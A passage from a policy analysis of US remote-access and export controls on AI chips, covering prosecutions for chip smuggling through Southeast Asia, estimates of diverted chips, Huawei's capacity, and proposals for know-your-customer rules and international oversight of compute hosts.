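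Malaysia doesn't require a licence to import AI chips or make data centres disclose who uses them. Since July 2025 it has required permits for American AI chips to leave the country, but its officials lacked complete records of who had brought chips in. On 1 December Johari told parliament that Malaysia couldn't enforce the American controls without knowing who the importers were, and that it had asked the United States for a list. Singapore had complained on 12 November that it received little information or help from US authorities in its own investigation of Megaspeed and other companies.

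The same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said he would accept an American condition that chips made in Malaysia by US companies could be exported only to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). But he would not agree to stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. His position is mainly about factories, so it doesn't directly contradict a rule about data centres, but it suggests that Malaysia will obey US rules on American technology while trying to keep its Chinese business. Anwar said the country had "no other choice" if it wanted to advance its semiconductor industry.

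Malaysia is in a similar position to Panama and Nauru when the FATF put pressure on them, except that Malaysia has something to bargain with. American companies make chips there, and Google has a $15 billion project in the country. Anwar raised Malaysia's position with President Trump in person, which the governments of most small offshore centres could not have done.

### Objections and replies

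The most immediate complaint is that hosts don't know how to comply. An executive at a cloud provider told the Financial Times that there was "no guidance on execution" while the 90 days were running out. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reported similar calls in Malaysia for guidance and support. The bureau can still change the rule, but it is taking comments until 19 January, only four weeks before the hosts' deadline. A bank in the same position would know what documents its correspondent wanted, because the checks have existed for decades.

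Morrison Foerster says the rule makes "significant but contestable" assertions about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that gave Chinese companies remote access. Hosts made contracts and borrowed money on the basis of the bureau's 2009 and 2014 opinions. If the bureau now treats some of those projects as violations, hosts could face penalties for arrangements their lawyers had approved. Wiley reads the new rule as narrowing the bureau's earlier position without entirely reversing it.

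The bureau calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Suppliers already needed a licence to sell advanced chips to a company with a Chinese parent, wherever the company was based, because such chips could help it develop weapons or carry out cyberattacks. A company that rents the same number of chips can train the same model. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the CCP, welcomed the rule as the end of a loophole that China had exploited for years (*Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). This is a strong argument for treating rentals and sales alike, but it doesn't address the objection to changing the terms for projects already under way.

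The rule also treats rentals differently depending on where the chips are. Nanos and colleagues point out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. Section 744.24 doesn't apply because putting a chip in an American data centre involves no export. A Chinese company that loses its chips in Malaysia could therefore look for some in Texas. American hosts might be reluctant to accept such a customer, and the US government could watch them more closely than hosts abroad. But a rule that bars a service in Malaysia and allows it in Texas is hard to justify on security grounds alone. The Remote Access Security Act could close this gap, because it would apply to remote access instead of the movement of chips.

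Huang had long made a different argument against cutting China off, which was that selling Nvidia chips to Chinese companies would keep them dependent on American technology. The same worry applies to banking, where overusing dollar sanctions gives countries a reason to build other payment systems. According to TechSpot, China's leading AI companies still rely heavily on Nvidia chips to develop their best models, especially in the early stages of training, even though their government has pushed them to use domestic ones. This reliance supports the rule in the short run, because the companies have a lot to lose. It also gives them a strong reason to find another supplier, and if they succeed, Huang's argument will look stronger.

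## Smuggling, resale and rival chipmakers

A host that Nvidia and the server makers refuse to supply may still be able to buy the same chips from a smuggler, or different ones from a Chinese company such as Huawei. It may also get by with fewer chips. Whether these options work depends largely on how many chips the host needs, because a few hundred are much easier to find than a hundred thousand.

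### The American prosecutions

US prosecutors announced at least six cases in 2025 and 2026 over AI chips bound for China. In most of them, a company that looked like a legitimate buyer allegedly ordered the chips, and false paperwork hid where they were going. Many of the shipments went through Southeast Asia.

| Case | Sum | What the sum measures | Charges and pleas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro servers, New York | At least $510 million | Servers allegedly sent to China in about three weeks | One guilty plea, one plea of not guilty, one defendant at large |
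| EarthMade Computer, Los Angeles | More than $300 million | Servers allegedly smuggled to China | Owner arrested in October 2026 |
| Order through Thailand | About $170 million | Servers the defendants allegedly tried to buy | Three people charged |
| Hao Global, Houston | At least $160 million | Chips exported, plus failed attempts | Owner and company pleaded guilty; two other people charged |
| Geng and Yang, California | Tens of millions of dollars | Chips allegedly exported from 2022 to 2025 | Two people charged |
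| Janford Realtor, Tampa | $3.89 million | Payments from China | Four people charged |

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced the indictment in the largest case in March 2026. A company in Southeast Asia allegedly bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, claiming it would use them itself. Prosecutors valued only some of the servers that then went to China, the $510 million worth sent from late April to mid-May 2025. Ting-Wei Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty to four counts in October, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of Supermicro, has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Neither Supermicro nor Nvidia is a defendant, as EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes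 for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) notes.

The Chip Security Act would accept on-site audits as a way to check where chips are, but this case suggests that such audits may be unreliable. In August 2025, Supermicro's compliance team recorded 2,107 servers at the buyer's premises. Prosecutors allege that these were non-working replicas and that the real servers had already left for China.

The Houston case has gone furthest in court. Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025, and the authorities seized more than $50 million in chips and cash, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*. The $160 million includes exports that failed. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) infers from the plea deal that 1,776 chips probably reached China, which would be worth $44 million at about $25,000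 each.

The other sums are also hard to compare. The U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) gives the value of the servers that EarthMade's owner allegedly smuggled, while Kovar's *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme* (2026) reports that the company received $176 million from two Malaysian shipping firms. The Tampa figure comes from Dennis's *Prosecutors Map Nvidia's Smuggling Route to China* (2026), which also adds four of the cases together to get about $974 million. That total mixes servers, failed exports and payments, and leaves out most of the $2.5 billion in the Supermicro case.

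Suppliers sometimes stop a deal themselves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an alleged plan to send chips to China through Thailand. The defendants tried to order 750 servers, 600 of them with restricted chips. Nvidia and Supermicro reported the attempt to the authorities, and the purchase fell through, according to The Daily Signal.

Other governments have begun to prosecute too. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, Taiwan, indicted nine people in a case involving 130 Nvidia B300 servers, 74 of which allegedly entered China. Taiwan is not in the G7, but most of the servers come from there, so its help matters more than that of most G7 members.

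### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company founded in 2023, rents out Nvidia chips in Malaysia and elsewhere. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 of them, in hardware worth at least $4.6 billion, according to press reports quoted by Epoch AI. When Nvidia listed the equipment at Megaspeed's sites, it found the equivalent of about 86,000 chips. Some or all of the other 50,000 are suspected to have gone to China.

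No court has ruled on this, and the gap alone doesn't prove it. The missing chips could have been in storage, or at sites that Nvidia hadn't visited. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggling includes the possibility that none of them reached China.

The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on the Entity List on 24 November 2026 but left out a clause that usually extends the licence requirement beyond advanced chips to lower-end graphics cards, memory and related hardware, according to *Congress scrutinizes Jensen Huang's return to Nvidia as Megaspeed restrictions raise questions* (Deutscher, 2026). The listing is an administrative decision and does not establish that Megaspeed diverted chips. The Justice Department has not concluded whether a former Megaspeed executive was a Chinese spy, the allegation behind Huang's brief resignation from Nvidia, and a finding that the executive was a spy would not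 show where the chips went.

Nvidia used to say that "there is no evidence of chip diversion" (quoted in Tom's Hardware, *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*), which is hard to reconcile with Hsu's guilty plea. The company now seems to take the problem more seriously. At the end of November 2026, it announced a new compliance officer, who will report to Huang and the board, and compulsory location checks for many foreign hosts.

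### Counting the chips that reached China

Epoch AI estimates that by the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips into China with the combined computing power of 660,000 Nvidia H100s (with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million). The central estimate is about 3% of the world's AI computing power and roughly a third of China's.

Epoch AI made the estimate in two ways and blended the results. One starts with publicly reported cases, which add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Some of the allegations may be false, and some of the chips may never have arrived. Many other shipments have presumably gone unnoticed. In simplified form,

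smuggled chips = chips in known cases that arrived ÷ share of smuggling that comes to light.

Nobody knows what share of chip smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI's central assumption is 25%, partly because estimates for tax evasion and corporate fraud are similar, but its range is 10 to 80%. If 150,000 of the chips in the known cases arrived, the total would be 600,000 at a discovery rate of 25%, 1.5 million at 10%, and under 200,000 at 80%.

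The other method counts sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal. For 2024, Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. At middle values of 75 sellers and 1,600 chips each, they would sell 120,000 chips. Epoch AI thinks about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, which brings its estimate of all smuggled chips to about 146,000.

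This second method borrows from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington think tank. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. Using several kinds of evidence, it put the total for 2024 at 140,000 chips, with a range of 20,000 to 800,000. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk later extended the CNAS figure through 2025 and got 452,000 H100-equivalents. The three estimates agree fairly well, but they share so much evidence that this is only weak confirmation.

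### The trade statistics

Nanos and colleagues at the chip research firm SemiAnalysis give a larger figure, saying that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. That figure measures the chips by the electricity they use. An H100 uses about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment, so 1.5 gigawatts could run roughly 1.1 million of them. Newer chips do more computing with the same power, so the total in H100-equivalents is probably higher.

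Most of the data is private, but part of the argument rests on public customs records. Taiwan records where it sends a server, while China records where the server was made, so a server shipped from Taiwan to China through Malaysia counts as a Taiwanese export to Malaysia and a Chinese import from Taiwan. China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China.

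Much of this could be lawful, because the same customs category includes ordinary servers. Nanos and colleagues therefore look at prices. They argue that only AI servers cost as much as those from Malaysia and Indonesia, which average $350,000 to $450,000 each. They estimate the value of this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026.

They call the public statistics "infallible", which goes too far. A high price means that a server probably contains AI chips, but it doesn't show that those chips needed a licence or lacked one. The Trump administration said in December 2025 that it would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China (McGuire, *China's AI Chip Deficit*), so some expensive imports may have been legal. Still, the records for Malaysia are consistent with their account. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025,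 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

The estimates by Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis may differ mainly because Epoch AI's stops at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for the Supermicro case imply a price of about $17,700 per H100-equivalent. At that price, $11 billion would buy another 620,000 in 2026. Adding Epoch AI's 660,000 gives almost 1.3 million, which is close to what 1.5 gigawatts could run. This rough check assumes that all of the $11 billion was spent on restricted chips and that prices stayed the same.

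Some diverted chips come from American data centres or warehouses. Nanos and colleagues believe the United States is the largest source of re-exports. CBS News found that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to companies in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

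How the government should respond depends on which end of Epoch AI's range is right. Supermicro and Megaspeed account for almost 90% of the computing power in its list of known cases, so if most smuggling is detected, officials could stop much of it by watching a few dozen of the largest buyers. If only a tenth is detected, most smuggled chips travel by routes that prosecutors haven't found, and the government would need a way to check on chips after their sale.

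### Can a host buy smuggled chips?

A small host that has been cut off can probably still get the chips it needs through smugglers or resellers. Some sellers in China told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and one described an order for 2,000. A host that needs 10,000 would have more trouble, though a few of the alleged smuggling schemes involved at least that many.

A provider that has been cut off would also have to pay more for smuggled chips, which Epoch AI says can cost 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. For 10,000 H100s at $25,000 each, the extra cost would be $125 million to $250 million, and the chips would come without a warranty or repairs from the manufacturer. A host with ordinary customers could hardly recover that cost because its competitors pay the normal price, but a host that charges extra for not asking customers questions might.

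Most of this trade supplies China. A host in another country would have to find a middleman willing to sell to it, and could face prosecution at home if local law forbids the purchase.

### Nested accounts leave better records

Chip smuggling works much like nesting in correspondent banking, in that a customer the supplier would reject gets access through one it accepts. In the Supermicro case, the front company allegedly told the server maker that it was the final user, much as an offshore bank might certify that no shell bank uses its account.

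But a US correspondent handles every payment made through a nested account. Although it may not know whose money it is moving, it records each transfer, which let Senate investigators reconstruct what banks had done years earlier. A server maker has a record of the first sale but may never hear of a resale. Investigators then have to find the machine or someone who helped move it.

Catching a smuggler does not stop the use of chips already in China. But one arrest may expose several earlier sales, so Epoch AI assumes a higher detection rate for chip smuggling than for some other illegal trades. Location checks would give Nvidia records more like those of a correspondent bank, but only for chips that support the checks.

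### How good are Chinese chips?

Huawei's chips are much weaker than Nvidia's, and it makes far fewer of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 950, has about half the performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. In 2026 Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

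Huawei nevertheless expects $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, and is on course for the largest share of the Chinese market, according to a Financial Times report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* (2026). It can lead that market despite its small output because Nvidia sells most of its chips elsewhere. In 2024, by contrast, Huawei reportedly made 200,000 of its Ascend 910B chips, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

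Memory is the main limit on Huawei's chip output, because US controls restrict sales of the most advanced high-bandwidth memory to China. Epoch AI estimates that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese memory alone, its output could fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028, mostly because Nvidia is growing so quickly.

Software is another obstacle, because developers have spent years writing programs for Nvidia's chips and moving to another design takes time. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that using Huawei chips delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model in 2025, and that DeepSeek was still answering most of its users' requests on Western hardware.

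A host with enough money and electricity can make up for weak chips by using more of them. Huawei has built a data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, with about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, the largest in the world. That is equivalent to roughly 105,000 H100s, about ten times as many as the host with 10,000 chips would have. So Chinese chips can already support a large host, though not one that competes with the leading American developers.

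A host outside China may find it hard to get Huawei's chips. Huawei based its 2026 forecast on orders it already had, and Chinese companies want more domestic chips, so foreign buyers are competing for a small supply. As with the Bank of Kunlun's payments for Iranian oil, the Chinese alternative works best for customers the Chinese government wants to help. But the G7 has little power to stop Huawei from supplying a host if Huawei has chips to spare.

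### Did export controls speed up Huawei?

Critics say the controls created Huawei's market. A Chinese company that can't buy Nvidia's best chips has to buy domestic ones, and Huawei can invest the proceeds in better designs. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) describes how a protected home market gives Chinese firms in general enough demand to cut their costs, fund research and justify bigger factories. Huawei's growth in 2026 fits that account.

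However, China wanted its own chip industry well before the United States restricted AI chips in October 2022. Its plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 dates from 2017, and it has since set up a state venture fund worth around $138 billion for AI, semiconductors and quantum computing, according to King's College London's *Will China win the AI race?*. Huawei would have received a lot of state support even without the restrictions.

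China itself has also protected Huawei's market. In 2025, after the United States again allowed Nvidia to sell its H20 there, Chinese regulators banned purchases of the H20 and another Nvidia chip designed to comply with US rules. The Institute for Progress (IFP) says the ostensible reason was to promote domestic chips. Deliveries of the more powerful H200 then stalled while the Chinese government promoted local hardware. This weakens Huang's argument that selling to China keeps it dependent on American technology, since the Chinese government seems determined to avoid that dependence even when it can buy the chips.

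Controls on Nvidia's chips send customers to Huawei, but controls on memory and chipmaking machines limit how much Huawei can sell them. Huawei can't meet the demand it has, so the limits on supply probably matter more for now. McGuire concludes that Huawei can't catch up and that the controls should stay.

The critics may still be right in the long run. Once a Chinese company has rewritten its software for Huawei's chips, it has less reason to return to Nvidia. If Chinese factories learn to make good memory, the main limit on Huawei's output will disappear. Nobody can observe how Huawei would have fared without the controls, but the evidence so far suggests that they increased its sales more than they improved its chips.

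### Managing with less

A host may not need many new chips if it runs models that other companies have trained. Developers of open-weight models publish the finished model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, so anyone can download and run it. DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 671 gigabytes of memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least

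671 ÷ 80 ≈ 8.4,

or nine chips. A host would normally use two servers of eight chips each, which leaves room for the text that users send. With 10,000 H100s it could run 625 copies of V3 at once, each serving many users. Even a smuggled batch of 200 or 300 chips would be enough for 12 to 18 copies. A model with twice as many parameters would halve these numbers.

Chinese companies have also learned to get more out of the scarce chips they already own. SemiAnalysis mentions processing many users' requests in large batches, so that a chip doesn't have to load the model's parameters from memory separately for each one. Another technique divides the work between groups of chips, with one group processing the user's text and another generating the answer.

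A host that rents out its chips for training has fewer ways to economise on chips. Its customers want to build new models, and the most ambitious customers need far more chips than smugglers could easily deliver to one place. Those customers would probably move to another host.

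## Who would set the standard and who would enforce it

A server maker deciding whether to supply a compute host has no equivalent of the FATF's recommendations or its published reviews of countries. The US remote access rule identifies some customers a host can't serve without a licence, but no international standard describes how a responsible host should behave, and no international body inspects hosts.

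Researchers have been proposing standards since 2023. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that compute providers identify their largest customers. In 2024, Heim and colleagues proposed further duties for providers. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) would judge countries instead. The proposals share several authors and are largely compatible.

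| | Egan and Heim | Heim and colleagues | Trager and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Hosts identify customers who use more than a set amount of computing, and the people who own them | Hosts also protect models, keep records, verify customers' reports and stop rule-breakers | Countries license large models, AI companies and data centres |
| Who checks | Hosts, under a new unit of the US Commerce Department | Hosts, under the Commerce Department | An international organisation checks countries, and their regulators check companies |
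| Penalty | Fines, and possibly no US chips for foreign hosts | Possible loss of the host's licence or its access to new chips | Other countries refuse AI products from the country and withhold chips |
| Adopted since | Commerce proposed customer checks in 2024 but never finalized them | President Trump revoked the order it built on in 2025 | Governments have not created the organisation |

### Checking the largest customers

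Under Egan and Heim's scheme, hosts would use their billing records to track how much computing each customer had used, with warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access. Egan and Heim proposed starting the threshold at about the level needed to train GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, so that only a handful of customers would face the checks. Hosts would also report customers who looked suspicious, for example because their funding was unclear or they requested far more computing than leading models need.

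The history of bank regulation suggests that such duties have little effect without penalties. According to Egan and Heim, US regulators did not enforce the reporting rules of the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston in 1985 led banks to file far more reports, but it also led to more evasion by customers, who split large transactions into small ones.

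An AI developer could similarly split a project among several hosts. The hosts could compare customer lists, though US competition law might prevent this. A cryptographic technique called private set intersection would let two hosts find the customers they have in common without revealing the others. The technique would not match two shell companies with different names unless the hosts also knew who owned them. Egan and Heim hoped that a new US requirement for companies to report their owners would help hosts identify them, but FinCEN exempted US companies in March 2025 and made the exemption permanent in August 2026.

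Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting chips to Chinese companies, arguing that a host can cut off a renter at any time, while a country can't take back a chip it has exported. They would have required a licence only for companies on the Entity List that wanted more computing power than the threshold. The remote access rule is much stricter on Chinese companies, since it applies to any company with a Chinese parent, but it imposes few requirements concerning other customers.

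The rule also catches much smaller projects than the 2023 executive order would have. The order set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations for a whole training run, while the rule limits how many chips a customer can use at once. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at full speed. If a customer with 757 H100s, just under the rule's limit, kept them running at 40% of that speed, reaching the order's threshold would take

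10²⁶ ÷ (757 × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 3.3 × 10⁸ seconds,

or more than ten years.

In May 2026, Tan suggested a narrower scheme in which hosts would strictly vet companies with known links to the Entity List and any renter above a threshold, while the Bureau of Industry and Security would review licence applications only for clusters large enough to train leading models. This would spare the bureau some work. US auditors have found that it already struggles to enforce its hardware controls.

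### Hosts as regulators

Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers do some of a regulator's work. For example, if a developer has to report the size of its training runs, its provider could compare the report with the chip-hours the developer bought. The provider could also pause a run that exceeded what the developer was permitted to do.

Relying on hosts to police developers works badly when the two are the same company, as with Google, or close partners, as Microsoft and OpenAI were in 2024. The host then profits from the project it is supposed to police, much as bankers in 2001 earned bonuses for opening accounts they were supposed to check. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks, a whistleblower scheme, and a register of chip sales that officials could compare with what each host declares. Governments might also license hosts.

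The US government would probably need new laws. Its emergency economic powers apply to foreigners, and only during a declared national emergency. The Defense Production Act mainly let the government demand information. In 2024, neither gave it a clear way to make a compute provider stop an American customer's training run.

Reporting foreign customers to Washington would also cause disputes with allies, since the EU's highest court has twice struck down agreements on sending Europeans' data to the United States. Heim and colleagues propose that hosts report a customer from an allied country to that country's government, which would share some of the information with Washington.

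They would like an international body similar to the FATF, but they see a weakness in the comparison. Most governments want to stop terrorist financing, while some may want to attract AI companies with lax rules, as Ireland attracted multinationals with low taxes. The history of offshore banking makes this contrast less convincing, since Nauru earned money from lax banking rules and still gave them up under pressure. A more serious difference is that the FATF's pressure worked best on small countries and those that relied heavily on foreign banks, whereas an AI standard would have to bind the United States and China.

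### Certifying countries

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization, which would certify a country if its laws met an agreed standard and its regulators could enforce them. Their example standard would require licences for models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations and for data centres with more than 1,000 advanced chips. The data centres would have to account for their chips, report customers who were training powerful models, and turn away unlicensed developers.

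These two figures are fairly consistent. At the same 40% of full speed, 1,000 H100s would perform 10²⁴ operations in about 29 days. But the 10²⁴ figure for models soon became outdated, as Trager and colleagues expected. On the same assumptions, training DeepSeek's V3 in 2024 took about four times as many operations.

Certified countries would refuse to import products made with AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries chips. In the strongest version, a country has to impose these restrictions to keep its own certificate. Suppose South Korea is certified and one of its companies could sell $1 billion of memory chips to an uncertified country. South Korea would normally be tempted to allow the sale and leave enforcement to others. Under this scheme, it could lose access to every certified market if it allowed the sale, so governments would have to act together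 to avoid enforcing the rules.

The scheme could also collapse quickly if a few key markets left, as Trager and colleagues accept. If the United States left, for example, certification would be worth much less, and other countries might leave too.

There is a precedent in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration assesses whether other countries' regulators meet international safety standards and can bar a country's airlines if its regulator doesn't. A similar ban on AI imports would be harder to enforce, because officials can see where a plane comes from, while AI answers arrive over the internet. AI also now helps to write so much ordinary software that customs officers could hardly tell which products to refuse. The ban on exporting chips would be easier to enforce, even with smuggling.

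### Four hard cases

Whether a host is "non-compliant" depends heavily on the standard. The table applies two of the proposals and section 744.24, the US rule's control on rentals, to four imaginary hosts.

| Host | Egan and Heim | Trager and colleagues | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checks its customers and openly rents 5,000 H100s to a Chinese company | Complies if it makes the required reports and the customer isn't on the Entity List | Complies if its country is certified and the customer has a licence | Needs a US licence |
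| Hides who its customers are | Fails if any customer is above the threshold | Fails if it conceals large training runs | Fails if it is knowingly supplying too much to companies from listed countries |
| Runs a training project that another country has banned | Complies unless the US adds safety rules | Fails only if the project breaks the agreed standard | Complies unless the customer is from a listed country |
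| Belongs to a government that trains its own models | Covered only if the scheme includes a host's own projects | Exempt for military and intelligence work | Covered only if the government is from a listed country |

A host that openly serves a Chinese company breaks the US rule. In 2025, for example, the Shanghai start-up INF Tech was using about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tan notes that this was legal, but if the chips were B200s, they came to about seven times the limit the United States set a year later.

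Governments cut banks off for similar reasons. Bank of Kunlun lost its US accounts because it served Iranian banks, not because it failed to identify them. But Stiglitz's argument was about banks that ignored common rules, and it gives much less support to punishing a host for its customers' nationality. If the United States treats an open host as harshly as a secretive one, hosts also have less reason to be open. The US rule partly deals with this by treating deliberate ignorance as knowledge, but investigators still have to prove that the ignorance was deliberate.

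A host that hides who its customers are is the easiest of the four to condemn, but keeping their work secret is different, because a developer may have good reasons to keep an unreleased model private. Some chips support "confidential computing", which stops the host from reading a customer's code or data. Heim and colleagues think the same technology could eventually let the customer prove a particular fact about a training run, such as which data it used, without revealing anything else. A host could then know who its customers are and whether they follow the rules while protecting their secrets.

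The problem with the banned training project is whose ban should count. If the European Union prohibits a project and Malaysia allows it, a Malaysian host has broken no law that applies to it. An American supplier that cut the host off would be enforcing European law in Malaysia. Trager and colleagues avoid this by counting only rules that governments have agreed on, but their method may be too slow. The FATF typically takes more than two years to review a country, give it time to improve and list it, while a training run may last only months. To stop the run in time, someone would have to order the host to pause it.

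A government that owns a compute provider would have to inspect itself. The provider may also need no loans, foreign customers or private network carriers, so outsiders could withhold little except new chips. Trager and colleagues exempt military and intelligence projects because they expect arms control to take longer than civilian rules. The exemption makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could avoid the rules by moving a controversial project to its army. India, Britain and Japan were planning more computing capacity of their own in 2023, and Heim and colleagues worry that such self-reliance will reduce interest in common rules.

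### Which governments control the chips

The G7 suits banking because its members issue the dollar, the euro, the pound and the yen, and are home to the main correspondent banks. It is a poor fit for AI chips because TSMC, ASML and the two largest makers of advanced memory are all based outside the G7.

A newer group, Pax Silica, comes closer. The United States founded it in 2025 to secure the supply chains behind AI. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) listed 20 member countries and the European Union in June. Taiwan attended that month's summit without being a signatory, according to TechNews' *台出席矽盛世峰會，美國務院：台灣是 AI 革命要角* (2026). On 15 November, ten of the countries signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) describes as an effort to coordinate the protection of sensitive technology.

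| Government | Role in AI chips | In the G7? | Pax Silica, June 2026 | San Francisco Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Design and cloud platforms | Yes | Member | Signed |
| Taiwan | Processors, packaging and servers | No | Attended as a non-signatory | Did not sign |
| South Korea | Memory | No | Member | Signed |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines | No | Member | Did not sign |
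| Japan | Chipmaking machines and materials | Yes | Member | Signed |
| Britain | Smaller role | Yes | Member | Signed |
| Germany | Optics for lithography machines | Yes | Member | Did not sign |
| Canada, France, Italy | Smaller roles | Yes | Not on the list, though the EU was | Did not sign |

Pax Silica's members have promised each other very little. The *Pax Silica Declaration* recognises the importance of "cooperation on the enforcement of our respective policies" to protect sensitive technology, so each country keeps its own policy, and none has to withhold chips because another does. Members promise to try to give "trusted partners" access to AI technology, but the declaration does not define a trusted partner or mention checks on the customers of data centres.

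The San Francisco Declaration defines what the ten countries want to protect and sets up five working groups, including ones on supply-chain security and AI adoption. Combs's *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (2026) says the declaration aims to combat the unauthorised transfer and misuse of technology. But Radar Digital notes that it creates no trade bans or treaty-like obligations. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed $250 million fund and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, with open questions about who will pay for and monitor the commitments.

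Bean, in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, thinks Pax Silica is the best-placed group of its kind, despite critics' objections that it is unfocused, centres on the United States, and leaves out Canada and Mexico. It includes most of the important chip suppliers. However, to use it against rogue hosts, its members would first have to agree on what a rogue host is and then write that definition into their own export laws.

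Older export-control groups show what a stronger commitment could look like. Under the "no undercut" policy that Trager and colleagues describe, members don't sell an item that another member has refused to sell. If the United States refused to supply a host, the host then couldn't turn to a supplier in South Korea. The main group for dual-use technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and decides by consensus, so it is unlikely to agree on AI chips. The United States has had more success with small groups. The Netherlands and Japan have cooperated with its controls on selling chipmaking machines to China.

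### Weaponized interdependence

*Weaponized Interdependence*, a 2019 article by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, explains how governments gain this kind of power. Networks for payments or data tend to grow around a few hubs, because newcomers want to join where most others already are. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect. The US Treasury, for example, obtained payment data from SWIFT after the September 11 attacks. A government can also shut others out of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. In 2012, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks that the European Union had sanctioned.

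Cloud platforms fit this account well. US law lets intelligence agencies collect information from American cloud companies about foreigners abroad, so Chinese customers who rent from these companies may reveal something about their work. Tan points out that the United States would lose this information if it cut them off. Chips fit less well. A few companies dominate because advanced factories are extremely expensive and difficult to run, not because every buyer wants to join the same network. Nvidia also has little control over a chip it has already sold.

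A common objection is that each use of a chokepoint weakens it, because others start building a way around it. Farrell and Newman raised this risk themselves. Tan describes cloud controls as a lever that the United States "can pull only once". Customer checks would also raise foreign data centres' costs, and some might switch to Chinese chips to avoid them. This matters because analysts expect Southeast Asia's market for data centre space to grow 42% faster than the rest of the world's over the next five to seven years. Heim and colleagues warn that withholding chips could hurt American chipmakers, and would work only while the United States and its partners keep their lead.

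Supporters of controls can reply that building an alternative takes a long time. Chinese companies have few AI chips to spare for export, and Europe's attempt to trade with Iran outside the dollar system failed. Saving the chokepoint for later is also risky, because China was already trying to replace American chips before the restrictions began, and the chokepoint may be gone by the time the United States wants to use it. The incentive to build an alternative probably depends on how the United States uses its power. A host that can regain its supplies by identifying its customers will usually find that cheaper than switching to different chips. A Chinese company that is cut off for its nationality can't regain access by complying, so it has a strong reason to look for an alternative.

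### Retaliation by China

In 2025 the United States extended its export controls to companies owned by restricted Chinese companies. China responded with sweeping limits on exports of rare earths, metals that manufacturers need for powerful magnets. Tan also attributes the response partly to US tariffs. China makes 93% of the world's magnets, and the American defence industry depends on them. The two governments then suspended their measures for a year.

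China can use its control over rare earths to negotiate the standard, and an offshore bank has no comparable leverage. According to Tan, the United States secured continued access to rare earths partly by suspending its new export rule. A host that had dropped its Chinese customers to comply with such a rule would have lost the income, even though the rule was later suspended.

Governments can bargain away financial pressure too, as the deal over North Korea's money at Banco Delta Asia showed. China has far more to offer in such a deal than North Korea did.

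### Unequal treatment

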